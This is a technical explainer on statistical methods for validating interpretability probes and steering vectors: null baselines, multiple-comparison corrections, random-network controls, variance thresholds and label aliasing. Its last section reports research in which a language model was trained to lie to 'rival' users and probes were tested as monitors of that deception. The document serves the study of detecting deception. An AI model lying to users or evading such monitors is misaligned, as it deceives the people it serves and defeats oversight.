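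For the difference in means, shuffling the labels produces nearly the same null as drawing covariance-matched random directions, because the difference between the means of two random groups is a random vector with a covariance proportional to that of the data. The two nulls can differ for a trained probe, because fitting can turn noise into directions that no simple random draw resembles. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer depends on a hint that had swayed the answer. In one model, intervening on the hint direction had more effect than intervening on a covariance-matched random direction in all three seeds. But a direction fitted by the same pipeline to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. A researcher who compared the hint direction only with random directions would have concluded that the effect was specific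 to the hint.

### From null scores to a p-value

After B null runs, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed score) / (B + 1).

If 2 of 99 shuffles match or beat the real labels' score, p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. The added 1 counts the real labelling as one more arrangement. If the labels mean nothing, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, so p is 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. Without the 1 in the numerator, a score that beat every shuffle would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

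When an effect is tested against B random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), and strong and weak effects can both reach it. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) reports eight tests that compare directions carried over between mathematics questions and film questions with 100 random pairs of directions. The observed effects range from 0.138 to 0.761, but p is 0.010 in all eight tests, the minimum for 100 random pairs. The observed effects and the null averages, which are all close to zero, are together much more informative than the p-values.

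With a large test set, a tiny effect can also be statistically significant. On 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples, an uninformative readout's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.006. An AUROC of 0.52 would be more than three standard deviations above chance but almost useless for detection.

### Correcting for a search

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best one. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. If none contained a signal and their scores were independent, the chance of at least one having p below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real figure is lower but still well above 5%.

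The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 26 layers, the threshold becomes 0.05/26 = 0.0019. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501 = 0.0020, so no layer can pass, even if its probe is perfect. At least 519 shuffles are needed, and with exactly 519, a layer must beat all of them to pass. With 5,000 shuffles, a layer can pass even if up to eight shuffles match or beat it.

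The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the reported ones by comparing the k-th smallest of m p-values with 0.05k/m. It also works poorly with coarse p-values. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* describes a search over up to 192 combinations of layer and position. If the smallest possible p-value were about 0.008, as in the example with ten topics, at least 16 of 96 combinations would have to reach it before any counted as significant.

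A maximum-over-candidates null avoids the problem by including the search in every null run. The researcher shuffles the labels, refits the probe at all 26 layers, and records only the highest score. The researcher repeats this 500 times and compares the best real score with the 500 recorded maxima. Since this is a single test, the threshold stays at 0.05 and 500 shuffles are plenty. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this method to compare pairs of models, with 500 shuffles and the maximum over all pairs of layers.

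Each shuffle has to be the same at every layer, so that neighbouring layers stay as similar in the null runs as they are in the real one. *One Mistake, Three Layers*, for example, places the onset of a signal at the first five consecutive layers that all exceed their thresholds. If each layer exceeds its threshold by chance 5% of the time and the layers are independent, five particular layers all do so about once in 3 million runs. If the layers always exceed their thresholds together, it happens once in 20 runs. Shuffling each layer separately would therefore make false onsets look far rarer than they are. The thresholds differ by layer because probes fit noise better in some layers than in others.

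Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied a maximum null to a much larger search, over about 32,000 features (dictionary directions) that a sparse autoencoder had learned for Qwen3-1.7B. They asked the model open questions about what fascinates it and practical questions about recipes and car repair. They then compared 1,633 open-question answers that used philosophical vocabulary with 1,994 practical answers. The test statistic, the largest difference in mean activation between the two groups over all features, was 31.55. They reassigned the answers to groups at random 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, with 95% of them between 0.60 and 3.34, and none reached 31.55, so p = 1/201 ≈ 0.005. A Bonferroni correction for 32,000 features would have required about 640,000 shuffles.

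The same null applies to every feature in the search. The feature that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied most closely had a difference of 11.87, also well above the null maxima. They shuffled individual answers, which is a weakness because the answers came from only 40 prompts, with 100 samples each. Shuffling whole prompts would have given larger null maxima, though probably not large enough to change the conclusion. The conclusion is also modest, because they had sorted the answers by vocabulary beforehand and any feature that responds to philosophical words would therefore pass.

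Researchers search over measures and cut-offs as well as layers and features. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tests whether four attention heads that matter for a task in Gemma 4 31B also rank unusually high on a measure of text copying. All four were among the top 38 of 192 heads, and 10,000 shuffles gave p = 0.0013. When the test used the best result across three measures and three cut-offs for each shuffle, p rose tenfold to 0.0133. The result remained significant, but the same increase would have made an initial p-value of 0.01 non-significant.

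Avoiding a search over layers is simpler than correcting for one. The test in *Excess Separability* uses one statistic fixed in advance, so it needs no such correction. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three sets, built the method on the first, chose the layer on the second, and analysed the third only once.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its trained weights with random ones. The activations came from 300 film-review sentences and were averaged over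 the tokens in each sentence. Several principal components of these activations correlated with the sentiment of the review at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

The correlations would probably disappear after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the probe's accuracy may well be real. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a sentence's average activation depends on the words in it. A probe can use this to learn which words appear in favourable reviews, even though the network has learned nothing, much as the word-count classifier does in the comparison by Wu and colleagues.

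The paper's remedy is to run the same probe on many randomly initialised copies of the network and calculate a p-value from their scores. On 1,000 review sentences, probes at every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from the scores of 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

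These results show that "better than guessing" is the wrong comparison for a claim about what the model has learned. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because the gap between the trained and random networks grew in the later layers, and failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. A probe that fails this test can still be useful as a monitor, but the failure suggests that a classifier that reads the text directly might do as well.

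It also matters which weights the researcher randomises. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The random copies kept the trained embeddings (the starting vectors for each token) and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning the probe predicted 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers the trained model was far above the random copies, so the trained layers had added something to what the embeddings contained. If the embeddings had been random too, the test could not have separated the layers' contribution from that of the embeddings.

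The paper also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible null. This null is useless for testing a linear probe's accuracy, because a probe trained with the usual penalty on the length of its weight vector will score the same when it is refitted to the rotated activations. It is more useful for testing claims about individual activation entries.

The paper sorts the ways in which an interpretability result can fail into four types:

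- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the data, seed or settings, or the researcher hasn't corrected for multiple comparisons.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly, as when a linear probe looks for black and white stones in a model that represents "mine" and "yours".
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
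- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** For example, a researcher measures that a property is decodable and reports that the network computes it.

The random-BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can handle the estimation error, and comparisons with random networks detect much of the mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem. For a probe, this means that very different directions can classify the data equally well, and more precise estimates alone don't change that.

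### Stability across refits

Refitting the probe on different samples and comparing the directions can reveal this problem. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) did this in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* for a 27-million-parameter model that solves mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states. For each of nine properties of maze cells, they trained probes with five seeds, each splitting the mazes differently, and averaged the cosines between the resulting directions. The model's activations have 512 entries, so two random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.035. The table gives the results for the state that the model updates less often.

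| Property of the cell | Accuracy (%) | Cosine between refits |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 100.0 | 0.79 |
| On the shortest path | 98.6 | 0.77 |
| Free | 100.0 | 0.76 |
| Passable but off the path | 98.5 | 0.47 |
| Corner on the path | 81.0 | 0.19 |
| Junction | 77.8 | 0.07 |
| Near the goal | 84.9 | 0.06 |
| Near the start | 83.0 | 0.06 |
| Dead end | 83.5 | 0.02 |

The probes for dead ends were 83.5% accurate, but their directions were no more similar to each other than random ones. If one of them had been published as the model's "dead-end direction", the next refit would not have reproduced it. Weak fits may explain part of this instability, since the study's main probes were considerably more accurate (96.6% for dead ends). Directions for the same properties were also more stable in the model's other state.

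Refitted probes can have very different directions and still give nearly the same readouts. Suppose activations have three independent entries with standard deviations 1, 0.01 and 0.01, and two probes have directions (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.995). The directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.01, but the readouts have a correlation of 0.99 because nearly all the variation in both comes from the first entry. It is therefore worth comparing refitted probes' readouts on the same held-out examples as well as their directions. If only the readouts agree, the probe may still be a good detector, but there is no reason to expect the different fitted directions to steer the model in the same way.

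Stability also helps judge whether two properties share a direction. In the version of the model that solves Sudoku, Rodrigues and Kang trained probes to detect digits that broke the row, column or box rule. The average cosine between the directions for the three rules was about 0.95, but refitting a probe for the same rule on different data gave a cosine of only about 0.71. Changing the training sample therefore changed the direction more than changing the rule did, so some of the similarity between the rules may come from their shared training data.

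The loss for a logistic probe with a penalty on the length of its weight vector has a single minimum, which every run should reach whatever the random seed of the fitting procedure. Testing the probe's stability therefore requires changing the data. Sparse autoencoders can learn different features from the same data, so changing the seed does test their stability. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that many features recur across seeds when the autoencoder learns from a trained model, but few do when it learns from one with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score well, so a plausible description is a poor substitute for checking whether a feature recurs.

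A direction can pass all of these tests and still track a confound. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the confound as well as to the property, so a probe that detects instructions to lie beats shuffled labels as easily as one that detects deception. The confounded probe can also beat a random network if the model learned in training to recognise such instructions, and it will be stable across refits as long as every sample contains the same confound.

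## What variance thresholds can and cannot show

Researchers often support a claim about a direction with a share of variance. They may report that the first principal component explains 79% of the variance, or that they removed the components that explain 50% of it. The variance along a direction is the average squared distance of the projections from their mean. The variances along any full set of perpendicular axes add up to the same total, so each axis has a share of that total. Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels and picks the axes so that the first has the largest possible share, the second has the largest share of what is left, and so on.

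Variance enters arguments about probes and steering vectors in four ways:

| Quantity | Usual purpose | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Share explained by the leading component | To argue that a set of vectors has one main direction | How concentrated the spread is |
| Combined share of the top components | To decide how many nuisance components to remove | How much of the spread goes with them |
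| Between-class variance relative to within-class variance | To show that a direction separates the classes | The class difference relative to the noise |
| Variance along a direction relative to a random direction | To check that an ablation could have had an effect | Whether activations vary much along the direction |

Only the comparison of between-class and within-class variance uses the labels, so the other three quantities can't show that a direction separates the classes.

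### A strong signal with 0.2% of the variance

Suppose activations have 2,304 entries, as in Gemma 2 2B. Within each class, every entry has variance 1 and no two entries are correlated. Half the examples are positive, and the class means differ by 4 along one direction. Along that direction, d-prime is 4 and the AUROC is Φ(4/√2), or about 0.998.

Along this direction each class mean lies 2 away from the overall mean, which adds 2² = 4 to the within-class variance of 1. The other 2,303 directions have variance 1 each, so the signal's share of the total is

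5 / (5 + 2,303) = 0.22%.

The direction separates the classes almost perfectly but explains about 0.2% of the variance. It would need a d-prime of about 96 to explain half.

If we raise the variance along one of the other directions to 2,307 without adding any difference between the classes, that direction carries half the total variance but has an AUROC of 0.5. This nuisance direction might track text length, for example. The signal's share of the variance falls to 0.11%, while its d-prime and AUROC stay the same. Any threshold between 0.11% and 50% of the variance would reject the signal and accept the nuisance direction. A small share isn't evidence of a signal either, since thousands of directions in this example have tiny shares and no signal.

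The between-class variance makes up 80% of the variance along the signal direction. This percentage is much more informative than 0.2%, but it depends on the share of examples that are positive. If only 1% were positive, it would fall to 14% with the same AUROC. D-prime doesn't depend on how many examples each class has.

Variance and decodability can also move in opposite directions in a trained network. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) trained small networks to reconstruct simulated two-dimensional fluid flows and tested how well they represented enstrophy, a measure of how strongly a flow swirls. Modgil looked for it in the directions with the most variation between simulations relative to variation within one. In one type of network, the best of three such directions had a correlation of 0.86 with enstrophy. Adding a training penalty that spreads information more evenly over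 the activations lowered this correlation to 0.52, but the R² of a linear probe for enstrophy rose from 0.86 to 0.93. The penalty also made the reconstructions about 25 times worse, so it is unclear why the correlation fell. Still, someone who searched only the leading directions would have concluded that the network trained with the penalty represented enstrophy less well, even though a probe could read it better.

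### What a leading component contains

Even a component that explains most of the variance may combine several properties. In Modgil's later experiments, a code of eight numbers controlled the network's output. Modgil wanted one direction in this code for the flow's total energy ("loudness") and another for how the energy divides between large and small swirls ("shape"). In the data, loudness and shape had a correlation of −0.82. For two standardised quantities with that correlation, the first principal component weights both equally, with opposite signs, and explains (1 + 0.82)/2 = 91% of their variance. This component describes how flows in the data tend to differ, but moving along it changes both properties.

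Modgil therefore searched for the direction whose effect on the output was closest to a simple rescaling. In three training runs, rescaling left only 3.5 to 3.7% of the change along this direction unexplained, compared with 31 to 59% along the first principal component. For shape, the advantage disappeared in the final test. A rule that took the second principal component found a valid pair of directions in three of five runs. A rule that first excluded directions that affect loudness also succeeded in three, though not the same three. Five runs are too few to prefer either rule.

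The share of variance that a leading component explains also depends on how researchers made the vectors. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that steering works differently on each prompt. They say every prompt has a main axis along which the target concept appears, and a perpendicular plane in which some directions help steering and others interfere with it. To find the axis, they took the difference between the activations for a prompt with and without an instruction to express the concept. They then optimised 20 steering vectors for that prompt, with maximum lengths from 0.1 to 2 times the length of the difference, and ran a principal component analysis on them. Across 2,451 prompt-concept pairs in the small model Gemma-2B-IT, the first component explained 79% of the variance on average, and the first three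 together explained 95%.

These percentages are weaker evidence for a three-dimensional structure than they seem, because every optimisation started from a rescaled copy of the same difference vector. If the optimiser had changed nothing, all 20 vectors would have lain on one line and the first component would have explained 100% of the variance. The 79% therefore partly reflects the starting points. A useful null baseline would repeat the optimisation from the same starting points with an unrelated target text and record how much variance the first component explains.

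As a different control, Gao and colleagues replaced the axis and the plane with random directions and compared how the loss changed. Along the axis, the average loss varied over a range of 6.05 for the fitted directions and 1.59 for the random ones. Around the plane, the ranges were 0.51 and 0.07. This is better evidence than the 79% figure that the directions matter for the model's computation, because it measures an effect on the output. Covariance-matched random directions would have been a stricter control.

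### Centring can remove the signal

Centring paired differences, which means subtracting their mean, removes the signal and also makes the share of variance misleading. For example, if two pairs have differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the mean difference is (3, 0). Without centring, the first component is (1, 0), and it explains 18/20 = 90% of the sum of squares. Centring turns the differences into (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first component is now (0, 1), which is useless because it is at right angles to the mean difference, yet it explains 100% of the sum of squares.

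The same happens with any number of pairs. Without centring, the analysis works on the matrix

δδᵀ + C,

where δ is the mean difference and C is the covariance of the differences around it. Centring deletes δδᵀ and leaves only C. Centring is harmless when the analysis uses the activations themselves instead of their differences, because the class means still lie on opposite sides of the overall mean. A reported share of variance is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which vectors went into the analysis and whether it centred them.

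Leaving out the centring keeps the signal, but the first component and its share of variance are still the same however the labels are assigned within pairs. Swapping the positive and negative members of a pair turns its difference d into −d, and the analysis depends only on (v·d)², which stays the same. If half the differences were (3, 0) and the other half (−3, 0), the first component would explain 100% of the variance although the mean difference was zero.

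Shuffling labels within pairs therefore can't serve as a null baseline for this percentage, because every shuffle would reproduce it exactly. The researcher can instead count how often the positive member of a new pair has the higher readout. If the direction carries no information about the label, this happens in about half of the pairs.

### Removing half the variance from emotion vectors

Researchers also use principal components to clean up a direction found another way. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) computed directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, averaged the results over all stories for that emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions.

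The resulting readouts sometimes responded to things that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on activations from emotionally neutral transcripts and took the top components, as many as they needed to explain 50% of the variance. They then removed these components from each emotion vector v:

v′ = v − Σⱼ (uⱼ·v)uⱼ,

where u₁, …, uₖ are the removed components. The idea is that variation in neutral text shouldn't come from emotion, so a readout that follows it is picking up something else. The step reduced fluctuations from one token to the next. The qualitative findings, which include effects of the vectors on the model's behaviour, also held with the original vectors.

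That robustness makes the choice of 50% less important for the paper's broad conclusions. The choice would matter more to someone using the vectors as precise readouts, who would need a reason to prefer 50% to 30% or 80%. The number of components needed to reach 50% could also range from one to hundreds, depending on the model.

We can compare the step with the methods that compute a direction from labelled data. Let λⱼ be the variance of neutral activations along component j, and δⱼ the part of the mean difference that lies along it. The three methods then give component j these weights:

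| Method | Weight on component j |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | δⱼ |
| Regularised discriminant | δⱼ / (λⱼ + λ) |
| Difference in means with the top k components removed | 0 if j ≤ k, otherwise δⱼ |

Removing components is a coarse version of what the discriminant does. Both reduce the influence of noisy directions, but the discriminant does so gradually, while the projection deletes the top k components and leaves the rest unchanged. Like the discriminant, the projected vector may be worse for steering because it no longer points from one class mean to the other.

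Whether the deletion improves the readout depends on where the mean difference lies as well as on the variance. Suppose there are only two components, one noisy and one quiet, and the noise is the same in neutral and emotional text:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference along the noisy component | 1 | 3 |
| Variance along the noisy component | 100 | 4 |
| Mean difference along the quiet component | 4 | 1 |
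| Variance along the quiet component | 1 | 1 |
| D-prime before removing the noisy component | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| D-prime after removing it | 4.00 | 1.00 |

In both cases, the noisy component carries more than half the variance, so the 50% rule would delete it. Deleting it greatly improves the readout in case A but damages it in case B, where the component also carries most of the signal.

For uncorrelated components, the exact condition is simple. If V is the variance along v and x is the share of v's squared length that lies along component j, removing the component raises d-prime only if

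λⱼ > (2 − x)V.

Removing a component that makes up little of the vector therefore helps only if the component's variance is more than about twice the variance along the vector itself. The component's variance is 100 in case A, far above the limit of 13.2, and 4 in case B, just below the limit of 4.07. The condition doesn't include the total variance, so no threshold set as a fixed share of the total can be right in general.

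Removing a property's direction from a vector also doesn't guarantee that the vector stops affecting that property. In an early attempt to find a direction for shape, Modgil removed the loudness direction from the code and took the leading component of what remained. The result was exactly perpendicular to the loudness direction, but in every run, moving the code along this new direction changed loudness about as much as shape. The geometry of the code did not determine how the rest of the network would respond to it. Steering with a projected emotion vector may likewise still change a nuisance property, even if the vector's readout no longer follows that property in neutral text.

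### The three-times rule for ablations

Too little variance along a direction makes it hard to tell whether the model uses that direction. To test this by ablation, a researcher replaces each activation h with h − (w·h)w, where w is the unit direction, and measures how much worse the model performs. If activations hardly differed along w, ablation removes very little information, and a small drop in performance is almost no evidence about whether the model uses w.

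*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains how a probe can end up with such a direction. Researchers commonly divide each activation entry by its standard deviation before fitting a probe. To apply the probe to the original activations, they must then divide each weight by the same standard deviation. Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 10 and another 0.1, and the probe gives both equal weight after standardising. Converted back, the second weight is 100 times the first, so the direction is about (0.01, 1). If the entries are uncorrelated, the variance along this direction is 0.02, while the average over all directions in this plane is 50. The probe may still classify well, even though the activations vary very little along its direction.

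Jiang compares the variance along each probe direction with the variance along random directions at the same layer. If the ratio is below three, Jiang treats the result of ablating that single direction as uninterpretable and reports the effect of removing a larger subspace instead. Most of the probe directions in the study had tens of times the variance of a random direction. The main exception was in a pretrained Mamba model, which carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. Jiang fine-tuned it to track whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even. The ratio for its probe direction averaged 1.0 and never exceeded 2.4. Removing a larger subspace destroyed most of the model's ability to do the task, but ablating the probe direction alone reduced performance by only 0.02%, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model didn't need the information.

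The limit of three times the average variance is a convention, and how strict it is depends on how the activations are distributed. If they spread evenly over 25 dimensions, a random direction has less than one chance in a million of reaching it. If nearly all the variance lies along one axis, about 8% of random directions reach it. A threshold set at a percentile of the variances of random directions at the same layer would be equally strict in every model.

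The rule also shouldn't be used to test the readout itself. In the 2,304-dimensional example, the direction with a d-prime of 4 passes because it carries five times the variance of a typical direction. A direction with a d-prime of 2 has an AUROC of 0.92 but fails because it carries only twice the variance. The ratio reaches the threshold of three at a d-prime of 2.83, or an AUROC of about 0.98. Passing the rule doesn't show that the ablation removed the information either, because the model may also encode it along other directions.

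High variance raises the opposite concern, that deleting any direction with so much variance would harm the model. Jiang therefore also ablated random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. This reduced the model's accuracy above chance by at most 0.4% in all 32 combinations tested, so Jiang concludes that the damage from ablating the probe directions was specific to them. But Jiang drew the candidate directions uniformly, which rarely produces one with high variance. Even if all the variance lay along a single axis, fewer than one draw in 100,000 would have 20 times the average variance. When too few of the 10,000 candidates matched, Jiang widened the 20% band. The controls therefore probably had much less variance than the probe directions with the most variance, which made the test easier to pass than it appears. Drawing the candidates from the covariance of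 the activations would produce closer matches.

### Agreement and separation as predictors of steering

Researchers can't predict from a high share of variance whether a steering vector will work. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested two other properties of the training data as predictors. The experiments covered 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, each with its own set of two-choice questions. For example, one question tests for a preference for immediate rewards by offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For 250 questions per behaviour, Braun recorded the activation at the answer that matches the behaviour and at the one that doesn't, and used the mean difference as the steering vector. Braun then measured the effect of steering on 500 other questions as the change in how strongly the model favoured the matching answer.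 Steering can also make the model favour the other answer on a question.

Directional agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. It is close to 1 if all pairs differ in nearly the same direction. Unlike the variance explained by a component, it keeps the sign, so pairs that point the opposite way lower the average. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. In the six behaviours hardest to steer, the differences were widely scattered, and some were at right angles to the steering vector.

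The other predictor is class separation, which Braun measured as d-prime along the steering vector. Behaviours with better separation were easier to steer, and this was also true when Braun measured separation along the discriminant or a logistic probe's direction.

Braun's results are compatible with the evidence that the best direction for detection is rarely the best for steering, because Sadeghi and Becker compared different directions for the same property, while Braun compared different behaviours and always computed the direction in the same way. A behaviour that the model represents clearly may be easier both to detect and to steer, even if the two tasks call for different directions. When a difference-in-means direction separates the classes poorly, Braun's results are therefore a reason to expect it to steer poorly, but not a reason to replace it with a direction that separates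 them better.

Agreement and separation can both be high for the wrong reason. If the matching answer were always labelled B, every difference would include the change from A to B, which would raise both predictors even though much of the vector would encode a letter. Agreement also has a positive baseline, because each difference contributes to the mean it is compared with. For n pairs of pure noise, the average cosine is about 1/√n, which is 0.06 for Braun's 250 pairs and 0.32 for ten pairs.

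High agreement also doesn't show that the direction found is the only one for a behaviour. Braun also computed vectors from seven prompt formats, some of which added instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well overall, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others.

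Gao and colleagues are more sceptical about prediction, citing *What Can We Actually Steer?* (Bas and Novak, 2025), which found that separation doesn't consistently predict steering across settings. They also tested whether prompts with similar difference vectors respond alike to steering. For pairs of prompts with the same target concept, they measured the correlation between the cosine similarity of the difference vectors and the gap between the steering strengths at which the concept first appeared. It was −0.034 in Gemma-2B-IT and 0.019 in a 14-billion-parameter model, and neither was statistically significant.

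The near-zero correlations concern individual prompts, while Braun's findings concern whole behaviours, so the correlations don't refute the findings. A researcher may be able to use agreement to choose which behaviours to try steering, but not to predict which prompts will respond, which is a serious limitation for a system that has to work on every prompt. The doubts about separation are harder to dismiss, because Braun tested only one model and one style of question. A developer working with another model would have to check the relationship again.

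### Choosing a cut-off and testing the result

A researcher who wants to remove nuisance components can first find how many stand out from noise. Parallel analysis does this by shuffling each activation entry separately across texts, which keeps the variance of every entry but destroys the correlations between entries. The researcher repeats the principal component analysis on many shuffled copies of the data and counts the first real component if it explains more variance than the first component in at least 95% of the copies. The researcher then compares the second real component with the second component in each copy, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails.

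The comparison is necessary because small samples inflate the leading components' share of the variance. With 2,304 uncorrelated entries of equal variance, every direction accounts for 0.04% of the true variance, but in a sample of 100 texts the first component explains about 1.5%. About 40 components explain 50% of the variance in that sample, but it would take 1,152 with unlimited data. A rule that removes 50% of the variance could delete very different numbers of components from the same model, depending on how many neutral texts the researcher collected.

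Parallel analysis can't identify which components are a nuisance, because a component that stands out from noise might carry the signal, as in case B. The researcher should also check how much of the direction's squared length is lost when the components are removed. Removing 100 random components out of 2,304 would delete about 4% on average. If removing 100 neutral components deletes 60%, most of the vector lay in directions along which activations also vary in neutral text, and the researcher needs to find out whether that part was a confound or the signal.

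Researchers should report results for several cut-offs, for example 0, 25, 50, 75 and 90% of the variance. Sofroniew and colleagues' check with the original vectors covers the 0% case. The exact cut-off matters little if the conclusions hold across the range. But if they hold only near 50%, the researcher has in effect searched for a cut-off, and any null baseline has to include that search. A researcher who needs a single value can choose the one with the best d-prime on a validation set.

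Like accuracy, separation has to come from held-out examples. Return to the example with a true d-prime of 4, and suppose the researcher computes a difference in means from 50 positive and 50 negative examples. Unit noise in 2,304 entries adds about 2,304 × (1/50 + 1/50) = 92 to the squared length of the estimated difference. This gives the following values along the estimated direction:

| | D-prime on training examples | D-prime on held-out examples | Held-out AUROC |
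|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 9.6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| True d-prime of 4 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.86 |

The training examples look perfectly separated in both rows. Real activations usually vary along far fewer dimensions, so the separation is less exaggerated. If the variation were spread evenly over 25 dimensions, pure noise would give a training d-prime of about 1. Braun's separation scores also come from the training examples, so this effect may account for some of their size.

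Principal component analysis of the same 100 examples would probably miss the signal altogether. In a sample of this size, a component can be distinguished from the noise only if its variance is more than about 1 + √(2,304/100) = 5.8 times the noise variance, and the signal direction's is only 5 times. Because it uses the labels, the difference in means computed from the same activations reaches a held-out AUROC of 0.86.

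## Finding out what a probe has learned to measure

If two properties have the same value in every training example, they give a probe the same labels, and researchers cannot tell from its scores on similar data which property it measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. It is the most extreme kind of confound, and it is easy to create by accident. For example, anyone who wants a truth probe will naturally train it on cases where the model answers truthfully, and in those cases the truth and the model's answer are identical.

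### Two properties, one set of labels

Jayabahu studied the problem with a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the flag's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters. The prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 on every trial, so a probe can't find the answer by detecting a particular letter.

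| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two researchers train probes on the same ally trials, one to predict the secret bit and the other to predict the prescribed answer. The labels are identical, so both researchers get the same w and b. Testing on held-out ally trials can't show which property the probe measures. Shuffling the labels or refitting on new samples can't either, because a probe for either property would pass these tests.

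On rival trials, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are opposites. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival trials with a secret bit of 1, and scores of 0.5 and 0.9 to two with a secret bit of 0. A trial with bit 1 outscores one with bit 0 in only one of the four pairs (0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The positive and negative trials are swapped for the prescribed answer, so its AUROC is 0.75. The two AUROCs sum to 1 for any probe and any model. Jayabahu confirmed this at 751 combinations of set-up and layer, but the result follows from the labels alone, so the check only tested the code.

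A truth AUROC near 0 on rival trials is therefore also a prescribed-answer AUROC near 1. This result could equally mean that the probe followed the prescribed answer from the start or that the model learned to hide the truth. Someone who looked only at the truth AUROC might miss the first explanation.

### Adding cases where the labels disagree

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, in three runs, until it lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, probes fitted to ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on held-out rival trials. Probes fitted to both kinds of trial, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs. The truth was still decodable from the final layer, so the near-zero score was not evidence that the information had been lost.

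In four reward-trained models, the mixed-fitted and ally-fitted probe directions had cosines of 0.53 to 0.59, so the mixed-fitted probe is not just the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed, which would give a cosine of −1. A weighted sum of the user's role and the prescribed answer couldn't produce the secret bit either, because no straight line separates the four rows of the table by that bit.

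The ally-fitted probes also ranked rival trials correctly in earlier layers and reversed the ranking only in later ones. In one run the AUROC fell from 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 to 0.008 at layer 27. One plausible reason is that the later layers prepare the output, so a probe fitted there detects the coming answer more easily than the fact behind it.

The mixed-fitted probes had about 700 training examples and the ally-fitted ones about 350. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Mixed fitting also needs labelled examples of the model lying, which the developer of a monitor may not have. Jayabahu did not keep the mixed-fitted probes' scores on held-out ally trials, so the results do not show that one probe works for both roles.

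The most serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. In a second version of the game, the model must work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues under a rule that varies between trials. In Gemma-2-9B, the mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay suggests that the probe read something the model had computed. But no model lied to rivals reliably in this version, and the ally-fitted AUROC fell only to 0.374 in one test and 0.285 in another, both at layer 40. A model that always lied to rivals and an ally-fitted AUROC near zero have been found together only when the prompt stated the bit.

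The labels also don't guarantee that an ally-fitted probe will fail. Two of the reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Both models appeared to lie about half the time only because a constant answer is wrong for about half of all bits. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting the lying rate separately for each value of the bit.

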